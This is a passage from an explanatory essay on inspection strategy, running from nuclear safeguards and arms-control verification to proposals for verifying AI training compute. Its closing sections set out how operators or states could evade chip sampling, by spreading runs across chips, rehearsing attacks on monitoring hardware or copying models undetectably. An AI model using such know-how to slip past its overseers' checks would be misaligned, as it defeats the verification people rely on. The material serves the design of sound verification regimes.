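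In the terms used earlier, each visit raised the miss probability β of the next one. Suppose an inspector increases her visits from 20% to 40% of market days, but the vendors learn enough from them to raise β from 20% to 70%. The detection probability, p(1 − β), then falls from 16% to 12%. Models with a fixed β omit this learning effect.

The evidence that more visits backfired is much weaker than the evidence on predictability. The difference between one and two visits a week could easily be chance (p = 0.28), and the researchers had not specified their tests of learning in advance. Even in their model, less frequent visits are better only until vendors have learned all the tricks they can. After that, more visits deter more. An inspector who finds that people are learning from her visits how to evade should therefore first remove the loophole, which in Chile would have meant fining vendors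 for frozen hake as well.

In Chile, the fisheries service sent letters and flyers asking consumers to respect the hake ban. In markets that had this campaign but no inspections, the share of stalls selling hake fell by about 13 percentage points compared with untreated markets, although this estimate is only borderline significant. Vendors there didn't hide or freeze their fish. In the one-site game, such a campaign lowers the gain g and therefore the inspection rate needed for deterrence.

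Drivers in Rajasthan also learned quickly, though they had little experience to go on, since observers at the control stations saw a checkpoint on only seven of 925 nights. In the areas with rotating checkpoints, accidents stayed lower for another 90 days after the campaign ended, which suggests that drivers were slow to notice the end or unsure whether it had come. Banerjee and colleagues used their model of learning to simulate other campaigns. Given what drivers believed at the start, the best campaign would last 100 days, long enough to convince them that the police were checking every road. If drivers had known the police strategy from the beginning, 20 days would have been enough, with 90% of checkpoints on the favourite road. An inspector who credibly announces her plan can thus need far fewer days of inspections than one who has to demonstrate it.

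Evaders who cannot fool the inspector may turn to something the inspector doesn't check. The Indonesian auditors examined accounts and construction but not who got the jobs, and in audited villages more of the jobs went to relatives of project officials. Olken considers this suggestive evidence that one form of corruption replaced another, though he notes that officials facing an audit may also have wanted workers they could trust. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite a similar case from Ecuador. When the tax authority there obtained better information about firms' revenues from third-party reports, which didn't cover costs, the firms reported higher costs and paid about as much tax as before.

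The equalizing principle predicts such displacement whenever a second method is nearly as good for the evader as the first, but it doesn't always happen. Banerjee and colleagues cite a study in Bogotá that found signs that property crime moved away from heavily patrolled streets, but little sign that violent crime did. Elsewhere, crime even fell in the areas next to the patrolled ones. In Chile, uninspected markets close to inspected ones did not sell noticeably more hake, although the estimates are imprecise. Displacement is probably most likely where an evader can easily do the same thing in another place, as a fish vendor can at her next market.

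### From many small offenders to one large operator

All of these studies measure how people respond on average. A police force that prevents a quarter of road deaths has done well, even if thousands of people still drive drunk. But an inspector who has to prevent one irreversible violation by one large operator needs to know whether that operator is deterred, and she can learn little about that from an average. She also cannot test her inspection rate on him. Even with 106 groups of vendors and about 900 visits by shoppers, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak could not reliably distinguish the effects of one visit a week from those of two.

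Small offenders learn mainly through repeated contact with inspectors. A fish vendor can try an excuse, lose 200 dollars if it fails, and try another the next week. An operator with a lot at stake has good reason to avoid trial and error, because one failed attempt may be a disaster. But he has the resources to study the inspection plan beforehand, watch how inspectors behave at other sites and rehearse his concealment. The inspector should assume that he already knows the loopholes on the first day. If he does, she gains nothing by holding back visits to keep him ignorant, and she cannot count on him to stay cautious for months after the visits stop.

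A single operator also avoids the coordination problem that probably limited evasion of the American air monitors, because he decides for all his facilities and keeps the whole gain from timing a violation around a published schedule. The average gap of 1.6% is therefore a poor guide to how he would respond. The gap of over 7% in counties close to the limit is a better guide, but even there the emissions came from many independent sources.

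Targeting may also be less effective against a large operator, because he can move a violation to a site with a clean record. The regulator in Gujarat could choose among hundreds of plants whose differences persisted from year to year, and no plant could pass its pollution on to another. The threefold advantage of targeted visits may therefore not hold against him.

The Danish result carries over only if the third party is independent. An employer and an employee usually have different interests, and the tax agency receives reports from both. A large operator may write all the records that an inspector compares, in which case their agreement proves little. The inspector would then have to look for records kept by someone the operator doesn't control, such as a supplier or an electricity company.

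## The record of real inspection regimes

States are the largest operators that outside inspectors have tried to check, and the longest record comes from nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons use their uranium and plutonium only for peaceful purposes. According to Nuclear Engineering International, its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites in 2023, an average of a little over two per site.

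### What the nuclear inspectors aim for

Most safeguards agreements follow the 1972 rules, which aim to use the risk of early detection to deter states from diverting nuclear material. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" and expects only that it rises with the agency's ability to detect. Inspectors therefore plan around quantities they can calculate.

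One of these is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for losses in production. Another is the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. The agency assumes that the state has already built the necessary plants, practised with substitute materials and finished the rest of the bomb. The last column of the table gives the 2001 detection goals, as reproduced in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005).

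| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

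When inspectors sample items, they commonly aim for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the material and the state. They keep the false alarm probability low, for example at 1%, because they have to investigate every discrepancy.

In the one-site model, a detection probability of 90% deters any state whose loss if caught would be at least a ninth of its gain if not caught. At 20%, the loss must be at least four times the gain. The agency has no estimate of the loss or the gain for any state. Its detection levels are therefore decisions about how much effort to put into inspection, and nobody can say whether they are high enough to deter a given government.

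### A sample size, step by step

Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, describe a uranium enrichment plant with invented but typical figures. It declares 700 cylinders of depleted uranium holding 5,333 kg each, and the inspectors want to detect the loss of 20,000 kg, one significant quantity of this material. Suppose they want a detection probability of 90%. The agency's standard formula then gives the sample size n as follows:

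1. Dividing 20,000 by 5,333 gives 3.75, so the state has to tamper with at least four cylinders.
2. Each of these escapes a random sample of n cylinders with probability 1 − n/700, and all four escape with a probability of about (1 − n/700)⁴.
3. This must be no more than 10%. The fourth root of 0.1 is 0.562, so n/700 must be at least 0.438.
4. Multiplying by 700 gives 306.4, which the inspectors round up to 307.

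In general, n = N(1 − β^(1/r)), where N is the number of items, r the number of defects and β the accepted probability of missing them all. A detection probability of 50% would take 112 cylinders, and 20% would take 38. The earlier approximation for small samples would have given 402 cylinders instead of 307, and the exact calculation gives 306. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the agency's formula never exceeds the exact sample size by more than three items in any case relevant to safeguards.

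The calculation assumes that all cylinders hold the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when the amounts differ and the operator empties as few cylinders as possible. If three of the 700 cylinders held 6,700 kg each, the operator could take the 20,000 kg from those three, and inspecting a sample of 307 would catch him 82% of the time instead of 90%.

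It also assumes that inspectors recognize every defect they look at. In practice, they raise an alarm when a reading is more than three standard deviations below the declared amount. With a quick method that has a standard deviation of 15%, almost half the contents must be missing before an alarm becomes likely, so inspectors add a few precise measurements, as in the earlier example with containers. A cylinder that holds its declared amount triggers a false alarm only about once in 740 measurements, but Bevill and colleagues' example has 137 measurements across the plant, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 17%.

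The thief can also combine materials. The plant in the example holds 500 cylinders of enriched uranium with 60 kg of uranium-235 each, and inspectors measure 44 of them. A thief who needs 75 kg, one significant quantity, would have to open at least two of these cylinders if he used nothing else. But he can take nearly everything from one, which gives him four-fifths of what he needs, and get the rest from the depleted uranium. Bevill and colleagues find that this lowers the detection probability to 11.2%, less than for any theft from a single kind of cylinder. Plans that set a target for each kind separately, as the agency has traditionally done, can therefore overstate the chance of catching a thief who compares all his options. The agency's inspectors plan their samples with software such as SAMPLAN. Bevill, Binner and Norman's *SAMPLAN* describes it as a tool for reaching detection targets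 with as little inspection effort as possible.

### Are the goals fast enough?

Cochran accepts the agency's estimate that a state could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days. He estimates that Los Alamos took nine days or less to make the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in 1945. He is puzzled that the agency allows itself a month to detect a theft of such metal. He also considers the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium about eight times too large, which would make the sample sizes too small.

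If a state needs ten days to complete a theft and inspectors come on the first of every month, it can start on the second and finish long before they return. If they instead come at random, with the same chance every day and one visit a month on average, they arrive within the ten days 28% of the time. They would have to come every four or five days on average to reach 90%. A fixed schedule of one visit every ten days would require fewer visits and find every such theft within the ten days, though some only on the last day.

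Cochran's more serious objection is that even ten days would be too short to act on. In that time, the agency's staff would have to write a report, its board would have to refer the matter to the UN Security Council, and governments would have to apply pressure. He concludes that states without nuclear weapons should not possess a significant quantity of such material. If he is right about how long diplomacy takes, more frequent inspections can make detection more likely but cannot ensure that anyone stops a state from building a bomb.

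The agency's figures are easier to defend as planning aids than as guarantees. According to Cochran himself, the technical advisers who proposed the original goals in 1977 described them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and the agency accepted them as such. The conversion times cautiously assume that the state has everything else ready, and they leave out the time for transport and final assembly. The agency says that it can offer credible but not absolute assurance, and in a brochure it adds that its funding has not kept pace with demand. Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, doubts that money alone would help, because the agency has no standards for judging how strong its safeguards are.

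Large plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel pose a different problem, because measurement error can hide a loss. Cochran estimates that this error typically leaves their books out of balance by 0.5% to 1% of the material processed. A commercial plant handling 800 tonnes of fuel a year, with 1% plutonium, would have unexplained differences of 40 to 80 kg. Even if we treat the lower figure as one standard deviation, with a false alarm probability of 1%, inspectors would detect the loss of 8 kg from the annual accounts less than 2% of the time. They also use cameras and seals, and the rules allow them to stay at such plants almost continuously.

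### Random and short-notice visits

The 1972 rules require at least 24 hours' notice for routine inspections of plutonium and more highly enriched uranium, and a week for other material. They also allow the agency to make some visits without notice, chosen by random sampling. At centrifuge plants, for example, inspectors can enter the machine halls at short notice, under arrangements that protect the operator's technical secrets.

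Short-notice visits to fuel factories are more effective because the operator regularly sends its operating data to an electronic mailbox before it knows whether inspectors will come. If they do, they can compare the plant with a declaration that the operator can no longer change. Inspectors see only a sample of the shipments, but the operator has to declare every shipment as if it might be inspected. The agency also inspects several plants at the same time, to stop a state from borrowing material from one plant to fill a gap at another.

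How often inspectors must make random visits depends on how long the signs of a violation last. Suppose inspectors pick four days in the year independently and recognize any violation whose signs are still present. They will catch 29% of violations whose signs last 30 days and 68% of those whose signs last 90 days. With 12 visits, they will catch 64% of those whose signs last 30 days.

Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2021), in *Random Inspection Planning For Misuse Detection In Safeguards*, calculate this probability for different ways of drawing the visits, along with the probability that a given plant is visited at least once a year. The two aims can conflict. If inspectors assign ten visits to ten plants by independent draws, each plant has a 35% chance of receiving none. If they instead visit every plant exactly once, a plant that has had its visit faces no further inspection that year.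 A prototype program called TRIPS helps planners choose among such methods within their budget.

These planners know the theory. In a presentation on random inspection schemes, Krieger presents the problem as an inspection game and asks, among other things, whether the inspectors want to shorten a violation or must find it within a critical time. An older paper, *A Scheme for Randomized Inspections*, estimated that randomizing could meet the agency's targets with appreciably less effort. The estimate covers only detection, not how governments respond.

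### Treaty quotas and challenge inspections

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Ten could go to bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, and eight to places that held only weapons not in service. The inspecting side gave 32 hours' notice of its arrival in the country and named the base only after its inspectors had landed. At a missile base, the host told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors then picked one missile to check.

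Each visit therefore samples one missile from a large stock. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, ten random checks would have a 65% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one in 100 did, the chance would be 10%. The quota therefore suited an agreement in which only large-scale cheating mattered. Both sides also had satellites and regular data exchanges.

The New START quota did not guarantee inspections once a party withheld access. The United States and Russia both stopped inspecting in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2022 Russia refused to let inspectors return, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty. When the treaty expired in February 2026, neither side had used its quota for almost six years.

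The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection", which needs no quota, of any site in another member state, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse, although it can shield secrets unrelated to the accusation. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection. During the war in Syria, where chemical attacks took place, the convention's inspectors worked under other arrangements.

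Members may have avoided challenge inspections because one of them has to request each one. Unlike a routine inspection, a challenge is a public accusation, which may fail and invite retaliation. In the one-site example, a visit was worth its cost of 1 when the chance of a violation exceeded 2.5%. If the political risk raised that cost to 10, the inspector would wait until the chance exceeded 25%. A violator who kept suspicion below that level would have nothing to fear from the challenge right. Alternatively, members may not have needed to use the right because it deterred violations. The absence of challenges is consistent with either explanation.

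*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a paper by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari from an April 2026 workshop run by Uppsala University, analyses 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. In treaties with more than two parties, an international institution supplied the inspectors in 47% of cases. Institutions used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

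*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses the same data and finds that institutions ran nine of the 13 challenge mechanisms but only 21% of all mechanisms. Negotiators evidently preferred to leave adversarial checks to a neutral body. But a neutral inspector doesn't help if a state still has to make the accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that challenges have gone unused when a great power backed the suspected violator, and suggest that measured anomalies should trigger inspections automatically.

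A third analysis, *Trust but Quantify* by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored treaties from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification is. New START got 56.8, close to the top, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no agreed inspections, got 18.8. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored 14 points higher on average, with many exceptions. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose. All three analyses count what treaties provide for, not what inspectors did or found, so New START keeps its high score even for years when no inspections took place.

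### Randomized patrols in American cities

Security agencies have applied the theory more directly than arms controllers have. From 2007, the police at Los Angeles International Airport used a program called ARMOR to decide when to set up checkpoints on the access roads and where to send dog patrols. Researchers at the University of Southern California built the program around a security game. Related programs followed for federal air marshals (IRIS), Coast Guard patrols in Boston harbour (PROTECT) and fare checks on Los Angeles trains (TRUSTS). The fast algorithms of Kiekintveld and colleagues, described earlier, came out of the work for the air marshals, who can cover only a small share of flights.

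The programs had to allow for people who don't behave as the simplest theory assumes. PROTECT treats attackers as likely, but not certain, to pick the target that suits them best, much like the thieves in the Leipzig experiment, whose choices were noisy. On the trains, an officer who stopped to write a fine missed the next train on the schedule, and the rest of the day's plan became useless. The researchers solved this by giving officers a phone app that worked out a new route from wherever they were.

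Nobody could measure whether these programs prevented attacks. Suppose an airport without any program would suffer an attack once in 50 years on average. It would still get through ten years without one 82% of the time, so ten quiet years after the police start to randomize say almost nothing about the program. The researchers had to measure other things:

- **Simulated attacks.** For airports and air marshals, they compared the new schedules with uniform or hand-made ones on a computer. These comparisons show that the schedules work against the attacker in the model, who may differ from a real one.
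- **Finds at checkpoints.** The airport police recorded weapons and other offences that their checkpoints uncovered. As with the drunk drivers in Rajasthan, more finds can mean better checks or more offenders.
- **Impressions.** In Boston, a Coast Guard team that played the attacker judged the harbour harder to attack after the change. Some local boat users thought that the Coast Guard had acquired more boats, which it had not.
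- **Passengers caught.** On the Los Angeles trains, the researchers ran a controlled field experiment, in which officers caught more fare dodgers with the game-theoretic schedules than with random ones.

The train experiment is the strongest evidence in this group, because passengers without tickets are common enough to count. But it measured how many of them officers caught rather than how many people stopped dodging fares, so a schedule that deterred every dodger would have scored zero.

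### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

The known nuclear violations show where states cheated when they knew how inspectors worked. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected Iraq's declared material and found it in place. After the war, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme, part of it close to the buildings they had been visiting. Iraq had cheated where nobody was checking, as the equalizing principle predicts.

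Inspections at the declared sites may have helped drive Iraq's programme elsewhere, but they didn't permanently protect those sites. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash effort to extract bomb material from its safeguarded reactor fuel, which the war interrupted. A government that expects war may care much less about being caught, so an inspection rate that deterred it for years can suddenly become too low.

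In North Korea, inspections at declared sites produced evidence of undeclared plutonium. The country admitted in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the agency's chemical analysis indicated that it had done so several times and therefore had more than it had declared. In 1993 the agency asked to inspect two sites where it suspected waste from this work was stored. North Korea refused, later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the violation, but the response to it failed.

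These two cases led the agency to look for undeclared activities as well as count declared material. Since 1997 it has offered states an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and search the dust for particles of uranium and plutonium. These particles can reveal work that ended long ago, because an evader who removes the equipment may leave some of them behind.

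In 2002 an exile group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, which inspectors had not found. In later years inspectors detected nuclear material at several undeclared places, according to the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the IAEA's board. The board had asked for a full assessment of possible undeclared material, which the IAEA delivered in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Particles of nuclear material can thus expose a hidden site years after a state used it, but such detection comes far too late to meet a goal of one month or even one year.

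Even the declared material became hard to verify after military attacks on Iranian sites in June 2025. On July 30, the IAEA reminded Iran that it aims to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month, according to a later agency report (IAEA, 2025). By November, inspectors had returned to many of the sites that the attacks had spared, but the director general told the board in a statement that full inspections had yet to resume (IAEA, 2025). Inspectors can meet a detection goal only if they have access, which the inspected state can withdraw when they most need it.

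### What a clean record can prove

Inspectors who find nothing learn much only if they would probably have found a violation had there been one. Suppose intelligence suggests a 5% chance that a state is cheating. If it would cheat at declared sites, where inspectors detect 90% of violations in a year, one clean year lowers that chance to 0.5%. If it would cheat at an undeclared site, where they detect 5%, a clean year lowers the chance only to 4.8%. Ten such years lower it only to 3.1%, assuming detection is independent from year to year.

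The IAEA makes a similar distinction in its annual findings. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol in force. For 61 others, it reached that conclusion only for declared material, because it had not finished evaluating whether they had any undeclared material. The stronger conclusion means that the agency evaluated all its information and found no sign of a violation, so its reliability depends on the agency's ability to find such signs.

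In the 1980s inspectors in Iraq reported no diversion while the country's secret nuclear weapons programme grew. In early 2003 inspectors again reported no evidence of such a programme, and American investigators confirmed after the invasion that this time there was none. The second set of inspectors had much wider access and had spent most of the 1990s dismantling the old programme, so their finding deserved far more weight than the first, and more than several governments gave it.

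Deterrence is harder to establish than compliance, because it depends on whether a compliant state would have cheated without inspections. If 100 states complied, the inspectors' reports would be the same whether none or 20 of them would have built a bomb had nobody checked, even though inspections would have deterred no states in the first case and 20 in the second.

The field studies of roads, taxes and fish varied inspections at random, which made it possible to distinguish such cases. No one can do that with nuclear inspections of governments, and when those inspections lapse, as they did under New START, the best way to observe violations is lost too.

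Evidence from the evaders can partly fill the gap. Captured documents, defectors and interviews with former officials can show whether a government considered diverting declared material and why it rejected the idea. The routes that violators chose are also informative. Iraq paid for a separate secret programme and turned to its safeguarded fuel only in an emergency, which suggests that inspections made the declared sites less attractive. But Iraq also wanted more bombs than that fuel could have supplied, so it would have needed other material even without inspections.

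## AI facilities: how often and how widely to sample

No treaty yet lets inspectors sample the chips in AI data centers, so there is no record to compare with that of nuclear inspectors. Two published models estimate how much inspection such a treaty would need. One starts from a detection probability, as the IAEA does, and calculates how many chips to check. The other calculates how much monitoring would make a secret violation unattractive.

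### Starting from a detection probability

Yonadav Shavit's model, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), relies on the snapshots of a model's weights that chips log during training. A single snapshot can expose a forbidden run, so the inspector has to find only one chip that holds one. Suppose an operator owns C chips and the run takes W chip-days of computing. Spread over T days, it occupies W/T chips. A chip drawn at random then exposes the run with probability

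q = h × W/(T × C),

where h is the chance that a chip in the run has logged a snapshot. If chips log one every ten days on average, h is 95% after 30 days. All of s checks miss the run with probability (1 − q)^s, so reaching a detection probability of D takes

s ≥ ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − q)

checks over the length of the run.

Shavit sets D, the probability of detection, at 90%. One row of his table covers a run of about 10^25 operations, which takes 115,000 chip-days on Nvidia H100s. If the operator owns 100,000 of these chips, the inspector needs 771 checks a year. A run spread over the whole year would occupy only about 315 chips, and each check would have a 0.3% chance of exposing it. A run finished in 30 days would occupy about 3,800 chips. Each check would then have a 3.6% chance of exposing it, and the 63 checks due in those 30 days would again give a 90% chance of detection.

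The operator therefore gains little by using fewer chips for longer. Shavit calculates that even a run 100 times as long lowers the detection probability by less than 5%.

The 90% figure applies only to runs that reach at least twice the legal limit. Snapshots taken before a run passes the limit can't prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped there. The inspector may also discover the violation as late as a month after the run ends. To catch a run earlier, she has to set her threshold at a fraction of the limit, which requires proportionally more checks.

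More chips and faster chips also make a given run harder to find, because the number of checks needed is roughly proportional to the computing power of the whole stock divided by the size of the run. For a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimated that catching a run of 10^25 operations would take 232,000 checks a year. That would require 232 inspectors doing 1,000 checks each, slightly fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. But if computing power doubled every six months, the same task would take 64 times as many checks three years later, or about 15 million a year.

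Shavit's method will therefore remain useful after his 2023 numbers are out of date. A limit that rises with the world's computing power would keep the workload steady, and Shavit expects runs near the frontier to remain detectable with few samples. But a limit fixed at 10^25 operations would soon overwhelm an inspectorate of the IAEA's size. More efficient training methods add to the workload, because smaller runs can then produce equally capable models and the limit has to come down.

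### Starting from incentives

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that have agreed to pause the development of more capable AI. One is six months behind the other, and either can secretly resume work. If the follower resumes at the start of the pause, it catches up with the leader after 12 months. The leader can resume too if it finds out in time, so the leader's response window is 12 months.

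In Gan's main example, each country gets 2.5 from a pause that both observe, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds, and 1 from the open race that follows a timely discovery. Compared with complying, a violator gains g = 0.7 if it succeeds and loses L = 1.5 if it is discovered in time, so the deterrence threshold g/(g+L) is 32%. Discoveries arrive at a constant rate of m per month, so the chance of one within 12 months is 1 − e^(−12m). This chance reaches 32% when m is 0.032. At that rate, a violation would stay hidden for 31 months on average.

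A country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time. Capping its chance of success at 10%, which is equivalent to Shavit's 90% detection, requires an m of 0.19, or six times as much monitoring. At the prices in Gan's example, this would cost each country 5.2, but the pause is worth only 1.5 more to each than an open race, so neither would sign. The most monitoring that both would accept gives a detection probability of 49%.

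The 32% is enough only if the inspector has judged g and L correctly and her opponent calculates as the model assumes. If g were 1.5 instead of 0.7, the threshold would be 50%. A government that regards one successful breakout as a catastrophe will also want to cap the probability of one, in case deterrence fails.

The response window also shrinks during the pause. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips, so that computing power doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later has more chips and catches up sooner, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

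| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Discoveries per month needed to deter | Cost to each country (gain from the pause: 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 |

Gan has in mind proposals such as Plan A, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, under which the United States and China would pause for five years. The cost overtakes the gain after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the countries could sustain the pause until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, they could not begin it. A two-month delay between discovering a violation and responding to it shortens the pause to 10.9 months.

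These dates are illustrations. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and he assumes that every discovery is true. He also treats being overtaken as decisive, even though in his simulation a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the waiting leader, and the leader resumes after 36 months and still reaches the final stage first. The direction of the result seems likely to hold with better inputs. As long as chips accumulate during a pause, an inspection rate that deters cheating in the first year may be too low in the second.

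### Many small visits or a few large ones

Inspectors can achieve Gan's m by visiting often and checking a few chips each time, or by visiting rarely and checking many. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose visits to a large facility arrive at a constant hazard of λ per month, and on each visit the inspector checks n chips drawn at random. The forbidden run occupies a share φ of the chips for T months. A check shows what a chip is doing at that moment and never errs. A visit during the run exposes it with probability d, and the whole plan does so with probability D:

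d = 1 − (1 − φ)^n

D = 1 − e^(−λdT)

The product λd is Gan's m. Suppose the run occupies 1% of the chips for three months and the inspector aims for a D of 50%, which deters an operator whose loss if caught is at least as large as its gain.

| Chips per visit | Chance that a visit exposes the run | Visits per month | Chips checked per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 1.27 | 25 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 | 36 |
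| 300 | 95% | 0.24 | 73 |

Larger samples reduce the number of visits needed but increase the total number of chips checked, because finding a second guilty chip on the same visit adds nothing. Even an inspector who checked every chip would still have to visit 0.23 times a month, or about once every four months, because there is nothing to find outside the run.

The best sample size depends on the fixed cost of a visit, including travel, security clearance and disruption. The next table gives the monthly cost of each plan, in units of the cost of checking one chip.

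| Chips per visit | If a visit costs as much as 10 checks | 100 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38 | 152 | 1,294 |
| 100 | 40 | 73 | 401 |
| 300 | 75 | 97 | 316 |

The cheapest sample sizes are about 40, 115 and 260 chips, respectively. An inspector who lives next to the site should check a few dozen chips per visit, and one who flies in with a team should check a few hundred.

A higher D requires more visits. With 100 chips per visit, a D of 32% takes 0.20 visits a month, 50% takes 0.36 and 90% takes 1.21. A run smaller than the plan assumes is also harder to find. If the operator needs only 0.1% of its chips for the same three months, D falls from 50% to 7% with 20 chips per visit, 10% with 100 and 17% with 300. D falls less with larger samples, which is a reason to choose them when the inspector is unsure how small a dangerous run could be.

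### When the evader spreads the run

So far we have assumed that the operator uses only 1% of its chips for the run. If it used all of them, it could do the same work in 0.03 months, or slightly less than a day. Any visit that day would expose the run, but one is very unlikely. With 100 chips per visit and 0.36 visits a month, the detection probability falls from 50% to 1%.

This case is extreme because the operator would have to drop all its customers' work for a day, and few training runs can be divided so neatly. But less extreme versions also work well. If the run uses 10% of the chips, it takes nine days and D is about 10%.

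Inspecting more often is a poor solution, because restoring a D of 50% against the one-day run would take 23 visits a month. Making the run leave a trace is much cheaper. If every chip keeps a reliable record of its work for three months, the inspector can discover the one-day run at any time in that period, and D at 100 chips per visit rises to 67%. The slow run also becomes easier to find, because it is visible for six months instead of three.

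| Chips per visit (visits per month) | 1% of chips for three months, no records | All chips for a day, no records | 1% of chips for three months, with records | All chips for a day, with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (1.27) | 50% | 4% | 75% | 98% |
| 100 (0.36) | 50% | 1% | 75% | 67% |
| 300 (0.24) | 50% | 0.7% | 75% | 52% |

An evader who can choose between the two methods faces a detection probability of 75% under the first plan, 67% under the second and 52% under the third. Frequent small visits are therefore better when chips keep records. If every chip holds a record of the run, checking 300 of them is wasteful, but inspectors need to come before the records expire.

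Records also keep a violation detectable after it ends, so fixed inspection dates work well. A visit every three months, announced in advance, would find every one-day run, with slightly fewer visits than the 0.36 a month in the second plan.

Shavit proves more generally that, as long as the logs persist, spreading a run over more chips never lowers the detection probability. The run produces the same number of snapshots either way, but fewer of them are duplicates from the same chip when the run uses more chips. With one snapshot per chip every ten days, the slow run leaves incriminating snapshots on almost 1% of the chips and the one-day run on about 9%.

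The records must be protected from an operator who wants to destroy them. In Shavit's design, the chip's built-in software takes each snapshot at a random moment, because otherwise the operator could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The operator stores the snapshot, while the chip computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The chip either locks the hash in its own memory or sends it to a server the inspector trusts. An operator who deletes the snapshot can't produce data that matches the hash. During a visit, the inspector compares the chip's serial number with the register, reads the hashes and looks for signs of physical tampering.

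However, inspectors who rely on records usually discover a one-day run only after it has ended. With fixed visits every three months, the delay averages six weeks. By then the operator may have copied the model to places no inspector knows about, and Shavit notes that such copies are undetectable and that ordinary computers may be able to run them. A six-week delay hardly matters if the response window is 12 months, as at the start of Gan's pause. But if the harm is done once the model exists, discovery can only lead to a penalty, so the inspector has to rely on fear of that penalty to deter the operator.

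### Auditing committed records

If the records are reliable, inspectors can do most of the sampling without visits. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the working draft on rival states, proposes devices that copy the traffic on a data center's network cables and send the inspector only hashes of it, while the operator keeps the readable data. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator must feed the matching data into a sealed computer system on the operator's premises. Both sides' equipment reruns the work there and checks it against the rules. The operator fails the audit if the data are missing or don't match their hash.

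The operator is committed because it hands over the fingerprints before it knows which ones the inspector will pick. Mailbox declarations at nuclear fuel factories work the same way.

Suppose each record covers an equal amount of chip time. The run in the example uses 1% of a facility's chip time over three months, whether it occupies a few chips for a long time or all of them for a day. An inspector who checks 69 records at random has a 50% chance of finding the run, and checking 230 raises the chance to 90%. Spreading out the run no longer helps the evader, and neither does knowing when the inspector will come.

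Sampling works much less well against small violations. One goal in the working draft is to detect forbidden uses of permitted models, such as fraud. If one record in 100,000 contained such a use, an inspector would need 230,000 audits for a 90% chance of finding one. An automated system might manage that, but only if each audit were cheap and false alarms were extremely rare.

Both Shavit and the working draft assume a "covert adversary", a term that the computer scientists Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell introduced in 2007 for an opponent that cheats only if it can still appear compliant afterwards. Unlike an attacker who doesn't mind exposure and can keep trying to break into a system until it succeeds, a covert adversary can fail only once. If each month of cheating carries a 10% risk of exposure, the chance of staying hidden for a year is 28%. This is why a random sample can replace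 complete surveillance, and why refusing an audit has to count as failing it.

The assumption is reasonable for a company that wants to stay in business and for a state that benefits from an agreement. It fails when a government stops caring what others think, as Iraq's did after it invaded Kuwait. A government might also hide its project until it is nearly complete and then stop cooperating. Random audits give no protection after that point, so other countries need to be able to respond before the government finishes the project.

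According to the working draft, a capable state can also reduce its risk of failure by building a copy of the monitoring equipment, rehearsing in secret, and then attacking the real system only with methods that worked every time. The inspector then can't count on catching it through clumsy early attempts. The draft also argues that the attacker would have to defeat several layers of equipment at once, using flaws that public testing has not revealed. That makes an attack harder, but nobody has yet measured how much harder.

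### Companies and states

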